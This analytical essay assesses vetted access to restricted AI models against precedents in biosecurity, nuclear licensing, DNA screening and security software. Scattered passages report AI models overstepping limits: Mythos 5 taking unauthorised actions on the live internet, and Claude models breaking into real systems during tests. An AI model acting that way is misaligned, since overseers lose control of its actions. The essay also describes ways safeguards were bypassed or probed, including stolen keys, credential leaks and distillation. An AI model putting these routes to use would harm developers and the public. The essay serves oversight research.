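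The absence of reported thefts is reassuring about crude thefts, such as taking a whole vial, but much less so about theft by a careful insider. The investigators who examined the Army laboratory in 2002 pointed out that a worker could take a few drops from a flask and grow more of the pathogen to hide the loss, so even perfect records might not reveal the theft. If Ivins did send the letters, the inventory would not have shown a missing vial.

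Misuse is easier to trace with hosted AI models than with pathogens, because the company's logs usually record what a user asks, and reviewers can check them for changes in behaviour over months. A scientist who takes a drop of anthrax leaves no such record, and Ivins's colleagues had to judge him by his mood and his bruises.

But monitoring has a base-rate problem too. Suppose 10,000 approved users each send 100 requests a day, and an automated monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless requests. Reviewers would get 100 false alarms a day and might wait months or years for a real one. People who see only false alarms learn to dismiss them. Professional users make this worse, because a monitor precise enough for the general public would probably flag their legitimate work far more often.

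Someone also has to act on a warning. In January 2026, officials at Detroit's airport stopped two NIH virologists returning from the Republic of Congo with 113 vials. Prosecutors charged them in June with conspiring to smuggle biological material and lying to investigators (ABC News, *Scientists charged with bringing deactivated mpox virus into US, lying to authorities*, 2026). Of the first 20 vials the FBI tested, 17 held deactivated mpox virus, and the government has not said that any of the mpox was infectious. The charges are allegations, and some scientists see such prosecutions as part of a federal campaign against them (The Spokesman-Review, *American scientists see prosecutions as part of federal campaign against them*, 2026).

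The events between January and June matter most for vetting. A whistleblower alleged that the Montana laboratory where the two scientists worked still let them in after they had been stopped at the airport. In October, the health department's inspector general opened a review of how NIH vets staff who have access to dangerous pathogens, according to Bureaucracy Times' *NIH Watchdog Opens Laboratory Vetting Review* (2026). The laboratory may have acted properly, since an accusation is not proof and an innocent scientist can lose years of work to a suspension. AI companies will also have to decide whether to suspend access when a monitor flags an approved user. Restoring a user's access is easier than replacing a ruined experiment, so these companies have reason to suspend early and investigate afterwards.

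An AI company could also test its monitoring by asking trusted testers at approved organisations to hide a harmful-looking project among their ordinary work for several weeks, without telling the reviewers. Real attackers are so rare that it is hard to measure how well monitoring works from their cases alone. The share of testers the reviewers caught, and how long it took, would be better evidence about insiders than the number of applications the company refused.

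## Can outsiders get in with false or stolen credentials?

An outsider can get access to a restricted AI capability either by winning approval under a false identity, for instance by inventing a company, or by using an account or key that belongs to someone the developer rightly approved. A stricter application process helps against false identities but not stolen keys, because the owner of a stolen key has already passed it.

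### Getting approved under a false identity

The United States controls select agents in large part because of a customer who lied about where he worked. In May 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a nonprofit that supplies microbes to scientists. He used the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. The supplier filled the order, but its staff grew suspicious when Harris called to ask about a delay. The authorities later found the vials unopened in his car.

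A private citizen could legally own plague bacteria at the time, so prosecutors charged Harris with fraud. He pleaded guilty and received probation. Congress passed a law in 1996, and from April 1997 laboratories sending or receiving a select agent had to register with the government and document the shipment. A supplier could then check whether a customer was registered instead of judging whether its letterhead looked genuine. The rule covered only transfers, and the FBI checks on individuals came later.

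The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has repeatedly tested a similar system for radioactive material, under which buyers need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or a state regulator. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes three tests with invented companies. In the first, in 2007, the NRC licensed one of these companies within four weeks. Government Executive's *Undercover officials get license to buy dirty bomb materials* (2007) reports that the investigators learned how to apply from the NRC's website and hardly had to leave their Washington office. They then altered the licence to allow larger purchases and faxed it to two suppliers, neither of which noticed the change.

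The NRC commissioner Edward McGaffigan said afterwards, "We've fixed the problem," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dirty-bomb material bought in GAO sting*. Officials would now visit applicants or sometimes have them come to the NRC's offices. But in the second test, in 2016, one of three invented companies got a genuine licence from a state regulator. The trade publication Exchange Monitor reported that the state official had accepted the company's assurances that it would build secure storage and hire qualified staff after it had the licence.

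In the 2022 test, GAO investigators set up five companies with websites and, instead of applying for a licence, made counterfeit ones from images they found online, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. Two American suppliers accepted the forgeries and shipped radioactive material, which the investigators refused at delivery. Each shipment was large enough to injure someone permanently, and GAO estimated that a dirty bomb, which scatters such material with ordinary explosives, could do billions of dollars of damage with that amount. Two such purchases could also add up to a quantity that would require a stricter check if ordered from one supplier.

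A third supplier, based abroad, asked the state regulator whether the licence was real. The regulator saw that it was a forgery and called the FBI. US rules did not require the supplier to ask, and it lost a sale by asking. For larger quantities, suppliers must confirm the licence with the regulator or through an official database. GAO did not try to buy those quantities, so its forgeries got past only the weaker check used for smaller orders.

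Three small tests cannot give a reliable success rate. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran a much larger one, described in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies without revealing the owners, and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards require such firms to establish who their customers are. Of the replies, 48% contained no request for proper identification, and 22% contained no request for any identity documents.

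Findley and colleagues also randomly varied the wording of the emails. Firms were no more likely to follow the rules when an email mentioned them, or even the penalties. When an email offered extra money for secrecy, firms asked for certified documents less often. Many countries have tightened their rules since then, but the experiment is a warning about business registration, which both Anthropic and OpenAI check. Registration proves that a company exists but reveals much less about who controls it.

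Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, tested 38 companies that make DNA to order by ordering pieces of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. Law enforcement knew about the test. They ordered under a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and gave the address of an office with no laboratory. They disguised the pieces, but only in ways that a supplier following US government guidance would have detected.

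Thirty-six of the 38 suppliers shipped the DNA. Only one of them asked for evidence that anyone had authorised the research. It asked because it had recognised part of the gene for the poison ricin, which the researchers had also ordered. It sent the influenza pieces without comment. Some weeks after police were due to speak to the suppliers, the researchers placed undisguised orders with eight American firms, and all eight shipped them.

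The suppliers broke no law, because US rules cover complete dangerous sequences but not fragments of them. Several firms told Edison and colleagues that they had recognised the sequences but shipped them anyway, since the sale was legal and asking for authorisation would drive customers to less careful competitors. The experiment therefore shows what sellers do when a check is voluntary and loses them customers, but it is weaker evidence of how often an impostor would get past a seller who was trying to stop one.

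The United States still has no universal requirement to screen DNA orders, and experts estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Legal requirements do seem to change behaviour. After France publicised its rule on longer pieces of DNA in 2024, suppliers that served French researchers began to adopt screening tools they had previously turned down, including free ones.

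Patchy checks can still have some value. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* that screening by roughly 80% of suppliers could be enough, provided attackers cannot tell which suppliers screen. Someone ordering a dangerous sequence would then risk discovery with every order. Someone who sends an AI company a false application runs less risk, because a rejection may look like an ordinary failure to provide enough evidence. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its Cyber Verification Program reapply after seven days.

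### How AI programmes compare with these tests

GAO's forgeries worked when the seller looked only at the document, and failed when someone checked with the office that had supposedly issued it. Adding a name to an issuer's own list is much harder than copying a certificate, so it is sensible for Anthropic to prefer evidence it can trace to a public registry or an issuer. It is also sensible for Anthropic to review applications for the highest tier with the US government.

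Other parts of an application, such as a website, a registered business and a promise to run background checks, resemble what GAO's invented companies supplied and would not have stopped its investigators. The smallest testing firms must show a registration at least a year old, which would delay an impostor but not deter a patient one. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, whereas the NRC took up to four weeks and still licensed a company that did not exist. Two days leaves little time to call a reference and wait for an answer, though a fast decision can still be careful.

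AI companies face some of the commercial pressure that DNA suppliers described, since a customer they turn away can go to a competitor. The pressure is probably weaker for the strongest models, because few companies sell anything comparable.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each false application had a 10% chance of approval, independent of the others, ten applications would have a 65% chance of producing at least one approval. Real attempts are not independent, because a reviewer who spots one forgery can look for others like it, and developers that tell each other about impostors can search for them together. No AI company has published a test like GAO's on its own programme, so nobody outside these companies knows whether 10% is too high or too low.

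### Using an account that belongs to someone else

Criminals who want a powerful model can steal an existing customer's access instead of applying for their own. They usually look for API keys, the long passwords that a customer's software uses to send requests to a model. Anthropic described a trade in these keys in its September 2026 report on misuse. Criminals find many of the keys in public code, mobile apps or chatbots where customers have left them exposed, and get others through break-ins or malware on a customer's computer.

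Brokers often sell the keys to the reseller relays that serve hidden customers. When one key stops working, the relay switches to another. Some sellers also cheat their customers. One group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly supplied a different model. It also installed software that stole customers' Anthropic logins so the group could sell them to other resellers.

A thief can resell a stolen key or use it to run a model at the victim's expense. The key also helps hide the thief, because the developer's records show the activity under the victim's name. In one case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took a key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to compromise a French retail chain, probe another company, and continue an attack on a nonprofit.

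An activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. The activist's software rotated between the keys, so its requests blended in with the owners' requests. The activist broke into at least four websites and took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing election campaigns, including some that listed people's political opinions.

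Relays also open accounts in bulk under false names, with fake or stolen payment cards. Operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. When Anthropic banned that pool, the operators quickly moved to a second. Banning ordinary accounts does little to stop an organised group because the accounts cost so little to replace.

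Later reports suggest that the problem has continued. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, October 2026) describes an attack tool that searches the internet for unprotected AI models and uses a hijacked model to plan and carry out break-ins elsewhere. The security company Symantec caught the tool with a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for models or exposed configuration files, or trying stolen keys.

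In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the agency attributed the lower cost of such attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers". It did not say how many attackers used resellers and how many used open models. If most used open models, better protection of accounts would have prevented few of the attacks.

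### What carries over to vetted accounts

Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary accounts and public models. Creating false accounts in bulk should be the method least likely to work against a vetted programme. A relay can open thousands of ordinary accounts with throwaway email addresses, but it would need a convincing person or organisation behind each application to a vetted programme. Anthropic saw seven Chinese AI companies try to copy its public models but observed no such attempts on the restricted Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

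That is encouraging, although the companies may have found the public models good enough for their purpose. Outsiders also used Mythos Preview without authorisation, so restrictions on access can fail.

Evidence from stolen keys and logins applies much more directly to vetted access. In the thefts that Anthropic investigated, criminals took the keys from customers' systems without breaking into Anthropic's own. An approved organisation is also a customer, and its keys could be exposed through its employees, suppliers or mistakes. Its access would be worth more to a thief than an ordinary account because it includes the exemption.

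Anthropic reported that groups had tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its keys to several developers' models. The same criminal then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days to try to get an unreleased version of Claude, but all of the more than a dozen routes the criminal tried failed.

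One person's failure is limited evidence, but it suggests that ordinary customers' keys do not give access to restricted models. A thief needs credentials from one of the few organisations that have access. Intermediaries make those credentials easier to find, because a single break-in can expose many customers. Anthropic offers Defense and Red Team Access through outside platforms that run on Claude, and each is another place where credentials could leak.

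For the current programmes, theft from an approved customer therefore looks like a more serious danger than a false application, because a thief only has to find one careless customer, while a false applicant has to get past a reviewer who is looking for deception.

### Which controls help against which failure

The companies' programmes rely on several controls. Most of them address only one of the two failures.

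| Control | Against a false identity | Against a stolen account or key |
|---|---|---|
| Live identity check | Makes it harder to invent a person or borrow someone's documents | Little, unless the developer repeats it after approval |
| Phishing-resistant login | None | Stops a thief who has a password or lures the user to a fake site |
| Short-lived keys | None | Limit how long a copied key works |
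| Managed devices | Little | Make it harder to infect the computer or sign in from another one |
| Usage monitoring | Can reveal work that does not fit the application | Can reveal a sudden change in how someone uses the account |

A live check compares a person's face with an identity document, which stops someone who has only a scan of a stranger's passport. But the person being checked may not understand what they are approving. The criminal who sought the unreleased Claude model also targeted other online services with a scheme that led victims to a lookalike page and passed their details to a real identity check. The victims completed the check honestly, and the criminal took over the verified session. No AI company has published figures on how often its live checks wrongly accept someone.

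The best measurements are of login security. Phishing-resistant methods, such as physical security keys, work only with the genuine website, so a user cannot give the login away on a fake one. Google reported in 2019 that security keys had blocked all the bulk and targeted phishing attacks in its study, while codes sent by text message had blocked 96% of the bulk attacks and 76% of the targeted ones. Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, estimated that requiring any second proof of identity cut the risk of a break-in by about 99%, and by 98.6% for accounts whose passwords had leaked.

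These large effects support the companies' decision to require such logins, but they concern thieves who try to sign in. After the real user has passed every check, malware can copy the token that keeps that user signed in. Anthropic described one program that stayed on victims' computers and sent the thieves each new session, so a customer who reset a compromised account would soon lose it again.

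Managed devices are the main defence against that kind of theft, because the employer controls what runs on them. Anthropic asks organisations in the Red Team tier to attest that they control their staff's devices, and those in the Specialized tier to attest to malware protection as well. It lists neither condition for Defense Access, which unlocks less dangerous help but will probably have the most accounts to steal.

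Anthropic is also phasing out keys that someone can copy and reuse. The upper two tiers already require organisations to turn API keys off. Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days, and will ban those too from 15 December 2026. Customers' software will instead have to prove where it is running to receive temporary credentials.

A seven-day limit on keys would have made a difference in the three-week case, because a key stolen at a random point in its life would work for another three and a half days on average, about a sixth of the time the affiliates had. The limit helps less if the thief is still inside the victim's network and can copy the replacement key. It also doesn't prevent fast attacks, and some of the affiliates' break-ins took only hours. Nobody appears to have measured how much short-lived keys reduce the misuse of AI models.

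Monitoring is the only one of these controls that works against both failures after access begins. Its record on ordinary accounts is mixed. Anthropic found and banned the attackers it described, but some had used stolen keys for weeks. The UK agency found that current AI hacking tools are easy for their targets to detect, but warned that later tools might be harder to detect. An intruder would be harder to spot inside a vetted cyber programme, because penetration testers routinely make requests that would be suspicious from other users, such as asking to test a system for weaknesses.

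Reviewers would have to look for other differences, such as a new location, work at odd hours or an unfamiliar target. Anthropic's standard approval covers security work on an organisation's own systems, so an attack on somebody else's should stand out. But the approval also covers independent research for other companies' bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, and a reviewer may not be able to tell immediately whether a test on another company's systems is authorised.

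Monitoring also requires records. The covert platform that virologists used to reach Claude hid their requests by using a service that kept no data, and even after the ban its users kept reaching Claude through partners with the same arrangement. If a thief took over an account at an approved organisation exempt from data retention, the thief would face looser safeguards, and Anthropic would have fewer records and depend on the customer to notice.

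## How earlier restricted programmes held up

Companies restricted powerful software, or knowledge of its flaws, to approved partners long before the current AI programmes. In the four programmes compared here, outsiders obtained the restricted material within a few hours to several years.

| Programme | Who was admitted | What they received | First known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | About 50 organisations | Use of a hosted model | The same day |
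| Meta's LLaMA (2023) | Researchers approved case by case | The model's files | After one week |
| Microsoft Active Protections Program (since 2008) | Security firms, about 100 by 2025 | Early details of unpatched flaws | 2012 |
| Cobalt Strike (since 2012) | Customers the seller had checked | Software for simulated attacks | By 2016 |

These four programmes are not a representative sample, because successful containment is rarely reported. They are better evidence of how containment fails and what an owner can do afterwards than of how often it fails.

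### A leak on the first day

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave access to companies including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant for finding and fixing flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic kept the model from everyone else because it could help attackers. Its engineers, some with no formal security training, had asked the model in the evening to find ways of taking over a computer remotely, and by morning it had written complete, working exploits.

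A few people in a private online forum started using Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public two weeks later, on 21 April. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and documents it had seen, and the group supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the members met in a channel for finding information about unreleased AI models.

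One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group located the model using that person's credentials and information from an earlier data breach at another company. The group therefore did not have to deceive anyone who reviewed applications, and none of the organisations in Project Glasswing appears to have been at fault. Anthropic had chosen those partners carefully, but the group got around the restriction through a supplier's employee who had access for a different purpose.

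Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not yet confirmed exactly how the group got in, whether it still had access, or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation, so it is unclear when the access ended.

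Nobody has reported any harm. The group said it was curious, and it reportedly avoided hacking tasks so Anthropic would not notice it. It also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models, which nobody has confirmed. A criminal could not have stayed hidden in the same way, because a criminal would want the model for the very requests that monitoring is designed to catch. But some of the attacks described earlier took only hours, and this group used the model for two weeks.

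The restriction also kept out people who had a good reason to use the model. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the forum group had access to Mythos before it was available to CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency.

David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Simple arithmetic supports him. If 5,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of sharing it with an outsider, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39%. With 20,000 people, it is about 86%. Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to as many as 200 within roughly two months, so the number of people with access may well have grown by a similar factor.

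Lindner also concluded that China must already have obtained the model, since members of a random forum had. No public evidence supports that guess. But a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit a contractor's employee, and it would be less likely to tell a journalist if it gained access.

### Files that nobody could recall

The forum group could use Mythos Preview only while it had access to Anthropic's systems. Meta, by contrast, gave approved researchers the model files for LLaMA, a family of language models it announced on 24 February 2023. Academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply, and Meta decided case by case. The licence prohibited commercial use.

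A week later, someone posted the files on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets users download files directly from each other's computers. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't remove those people had already saved. About a week after that, a programmer had the smallest version running on an ordinary laptop. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, and Meta would have had trouble tracing the leak because so many people held identical copies.

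Two US senators wrote to Meta that June, warning that the leak could help people commit fraud and write malware. No serious attack has been traced to the leak. LLaMA was weak by today's standards, and Meta offered the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone in July 2023. The leak did little damage because the model was not very dangerous, but a much more dangerous model could have leaked in the same way.

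Cobalt Strike shows what can happen when leaked files are useful to criminals. It is a commercial program that lets security testers imitate an intruder by controlling computers inside a client's network from a server outside it. Its makers vetted customers before selling it. By 2016, one gang of bank robbers was using it so heavily that investigators named the gang Cobalt. Criminals mostly used pirated copies with the licence check removed. Microsoft later linked ransomware gangs that used such copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries.

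Some criminals also got past the check on customers. The journalist Brian Krebs, who read leaked chats from the ransomware gang Conti, reported that the gang spent about $60,000 to get a genuine licence. Half paid for the licence, and half went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for the gang. The seller could have checked that company thoroughly and still approved the sale.

The restriction on Cobalt Strike, a tool for testing network security, had some effect. In 2022, Google found that pirated copies were usually at least one release behind the current version, so paying customers had a small lead. In 2023, a US court let the tool's owner, Fortra, along with Microsoft and a healthcare security group, seize or disable servers that ran pirated copies. In June 2024, police in several countries gave hosting companies a list of 690 internet addresses linked to criminal use, and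 the companies took down 593 within a week. By March 2025, Fortra was finding 80% fewer unauthorised copies than two years earlier.

An 80% fall is impressive for software that criminals had been using for most of a decade. But Fortra counted the copies it could see on the internet, not attacks. Criminals could hide their servers better or move to similar tools, including Sliver, which is free and open-source. Nobody has measured how many attacks the crackdown prevented.

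It would also be hard to repeat with an AI model. A Cobalt Strike operator needs a server that victims' computers can reach, and investigators can search the internet for such servers. Someone with a model's files can run them on a private machine with no outside connection, so investigators may have no server to find.

### Partners who passed on secrets

Since 2008, Microsoft has told approved security firms about flaws in its software before it publishes the repairs. It normally publishes repairs monthly, and attackers study each one to work out which flaw it closes. The early notice lets the firms' products block attacks from the day a repair is published. Partners promise to keep the details secret, and have received them between a day and two weeks ahead, depending on their standing.

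The clearest failure of a restricted programme came in March 2012. Within days of Microsoft fixing a serious flaw in Windows, code that triggered it appeared on a Chinese website. The Italian researcher who had discovered the flaw recognised data from his confidential report in the code. Microsoft concluded that a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its agreement and expelled the firm from the programme.

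Two later cases did far more damage, but partners were much less clearly to blame. In February 2021, Microsoft told partners about flaws in its email server software, Exchange. Attacks surged five days later and eventually reached tens of thousands of organisations. Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked the details. But the first attacks dated from January, before Microsoft had told partners about the flaws, so a leak could explain only the later surge.

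The second case concerned flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft began notifying partners on 24 June 2025 and sent the last notice on 7 July. Attackers tried to exploit the flaws that day, one day before Microsoft released the fixes. They compromised hundreds of organisations, including the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys details of flaws from researchers and reports them to manufacturers, thought a leak from the programme was the most likely explanation. But a researcher had demonstrated the attack at a public contest in May, and others could have worked it out independently.

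In August 2025, Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to firms in countries, such as China, that require them to report flaws to the government. These firms would instead get a written description when the repair came out. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to tell a ministry about certain flaws within 48 hours, so even an honest, well-run Chinese partner could be legally obliged to pass the secret on. Checking only an applicant's own record would not reveal this obligation.

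The programme has nevertheless run for 18 years with one confirmed leak, a better record than the other three programmes have. This may be partly because partners have to keep each secret only until customers install the repair, usually days or weeks. As Esvelt pointed out, biology has no comparable repair, so partners in a biology programme would have to keep secrets for much longer.

Proving who leaked information is also harder than proving who used a hosted model. Microsoft knew which firms it had told and when, but it could not see what their employees did with the details. Microsoft has never publicly named a culprit in the Exchange or SharePoint cases.

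### Cutting off access

A developer that hosts a model can stop everyone from using it within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The order described earlier arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic announced the same day that it was switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Meta could not have withdrawn LLaMA this way a week after releasing it.

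The episode also shows how blunt this power can be. Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of shutting out foreign nationals, including some of its own staff. Approved defenders therefore lost Mythos 5 too. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake because the suspected trick for getting past Fable's safeguards had revealed only a few minor flaws, all of them already known and within the ability of other public models to find.

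Cutting off a single user for misuse is less disruptive, but the developer first has to know about it. Anthropic could have shut out the forum group on 7 April if it had noticed them that day. In a statement two weeks later, Anthropic said it was looking into a report, which suggests that it learned of the problem from journalists.

Hosting also doesn't completely prevent copying. Alibaba's operators copied Claude's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In Anthropic's own experiments, distilling a strong model could help give the copy dangerous biological or cyber abilities, even when the answers contained little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards did not carry over to the copy. Some of a hosted model's abilities can therefore end up in files that nobody can recall.

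Vetted access should make such copying harder, because copying takes a huge number of requests. Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, exchanged more than 3.4 million messages with Claude in 17 days of June and July 2026, or about 200,000 a day. In one ten-day operation, it rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts. An organisation in Anthropic's Red Team tier can have at most 75 users, so each would have to send about 2,700 requests a day to match Zhipu's rate. Automated agents could send that many, but Anthropic would have only one customer to investigate and would already know who it was.

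### The record of detected misuse

In contrast to these failures, Anthropic gave an encouraging account in the September 2026 misuse report described above. It wrote that none of its cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, except for one case of distillation. On cyberattacks, it wrote that "no malicious activity was found on Claude Fable or Mythos".

The exception appears to be Zhipu, which tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities but eventually gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempts. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, both of which they judged to have weaker safeguards, and Zhipu went on to release GLM 5.3. This is good evidence that safeguards can frustrate a capable and persistent adversary. It is also evidence that the adversary will switch to other models.

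But Fable is a public model, so its good record is a success for filters. Only the Mythos models' record is evidence about vetting. The report also covers December 2025 to August 2026, and for much of that time neither kind of model was available. Approved partners had Mythos Preview for less than five months, and the public had Fable 5 for about nine weeks, because it came out in June and was then suspended. Other Claude models were available throughout, so they would have produced more cases even if people had misused every model at the same rate.

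Anthropic also published only its most notable cases. The forum group used Mythos Preview during the period, but this evidently did not count as misuse, presumably because the group did nothing malicious with the model. So a programme can have no recorded misuse even though its access controls have failed.

How reassuring it is that no serious misuse has been found depends mainly on how likely Anthropic was to detect it. Suppose an observer, before looking at the record, thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody has seriously misused a restricted model. If Anthropic would detect such misuse 90% of the time, finding none should lower that estimate to about 4%. If it would detect misuse only 30% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 23%.

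No published figure shows which is closer, but Anthropic missed an incident in one search of its own records. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. An outside partner had connected the models to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, and that in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

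Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This shows that a developer can check hundreds of millions of records thoroughly once it knows what to look for. But these were mainly records of Anthropic's own tests and training, which it was entitled to read. Access to customers' records is more limited. For Fable, Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, so an investigator who first hears of a problem two months later may find that the relevant records are gone.

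Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have disclosed a case in which an approved member of its access programmes deliberately used a model to cause harm. The closest case is the contractor's employee whose credentials gave the forum access to Mythos Preview. That person had legitimate access and, if the reports are right, let others use it.

Trusted testers have also lost control of models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond the intended limits in tests by two outside partners. These incidents were accidents rather than misuse, but they became public within months, which suggests that both companies will sometimes publish embarrassing findings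 about their partners.

The programmes are very young. OpenAI's first one for cybersecurity began in February 2026, and in August the company was still planning stronger measures to keep unauthorised users from joining, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Microsoft's programme ran for more than three years before its first confirmed leak, and Peter Williams sold his employer's hacking tools for about three years before he was caught. Ten months without a known case of deliberate misuse could therefore mean either that a programme works or that its first serious insider has not yet been found.

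## Do trained users cause accidents?

Background checks are meant to identify people who might do harm on purpose, but a well-meaning scientist with a clean record can still spill a culture or aim a hacking tool at the wrong computer. Vetting affects such mistakes only indirectly. A small programme gives fewer people the chance to make them, and one that requires qualifications may admit more careful people. But approved users also do the most hazardous work, with some of the safeguards off. Filters that block deliberate attacks also block accidental ones, so exempting users from them removes a protection against accidents too.

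The longest record of accidents among trained, vetted people comes from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

### How often laboratories have accidents

American laboratories must immediately report any release of a select agent. A release is any event that exposes a worker to the agent or lets it past the primary containment barriers, such as the ventilated cabinet in which staff open samples. A needlestick, a bite from an infected animal or a spill on the laboratory floor can count, even if the agent never escapes the laboratory.

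The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases in 2024. Registered laboratories, whose staff have passed the FBI check, filed 83 of them. The other 190 came from unregistered organisations such as hospital and diagnostic laboratories, where staff may open a patient's sample without knowing what is in it. Nobody fell ill after any of these releases, and no infection spread among workers or outside a laboratory.

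The 83 reports amount to roughly one for every three of the 230 registered organisations, or one for every 107 of the 8,902 approved people. Registered laboratories gave 69 people medical monitoring or treatment, compared with 876 at unregistered ones. Nobody knows how many people at unregistered laboratories handled such samples, so these figures can't show whether trained staff have a lower accident rate. The lower number at registered laboratories may also have more to do with staff knowing what was in the sample than with their having passed an FBI check.

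One year without an illness is a short record, but Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012) reviewed the programme's reports from 2004 to 2010. They found 639 releases and 11 laboratory-acquired infections, none fatal. About 10,000 people had approved access at the time, so there was around one infection for every 6,400 person-years of access. Small accidents are evidently routine among vetted staff, while infections are uncommon and spread to the public is even rarer.

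These figures describe the most closely supervised part of biology. The Federal Select Agent Program reports no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003 from work with select agents in regulated laboratories. But in 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died of infection with a weakened plague strain that the rules did not cover. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), no other federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties, and federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research.

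Blacksell and colleagues (2024) reviewed journal articles and media reports from around the world for 2000 to 2021. They found 309 people with laboratory-acquired infections, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes of pathogens from laboratories. One type of salmonella caused half the infections, many of them in outbreaks linked to teaching laboratories, where students have had little training. Manheim and Lewis (2021) catalogued 71 events between 1975 and 2016 in which people's decisions or mistakes exposed somebody to a highly infectious pathogen. Some of those events were deliberate rather than accidental.

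Both counts are minimums. A worker with a mild fever may never connect it with the laboratory, and an institution that does make the connection may choose not to report it. Neither count can be turned into an accident rate, because nobody has counted the people who did similar work without an accident.

### Three accidents and what failed

In spring 2004, about nine months after health authorities stopped the SARS epidemic, two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing separately caught the virus at work. One, a graduate student, travelled by train to her home province while ill. Her mother caught the disease and died. A nurse who treated the student also fell ill and infected others, and the outbreak reached nine people before quarantine ended it.

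China's health ministry blamed virus samples that staff had treated to kill the virus and then moved from a high-security laboratory to an ordinary one. Nobody had properly confirmed that the treatment worked. The institute was also slow to recognise that its own staff were infected, and about four weeks passed between the student's first symptoms and the public announcement.

Ten years later, a very similar accident happened at a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) laboratory in Atlanta that specialised in responding to bioterrorism. In June 2014 its staff treated anthrax with acid, saw no growth after 24 hours, and sent the material to less secure laboratories, where people handled it without protection. More than a week after the treatment, somebody noticed bacteria growing on plates that had stayed in the incubator. Dozens of employees were potentially exposed, and many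 took antibiotics, but none became ill.

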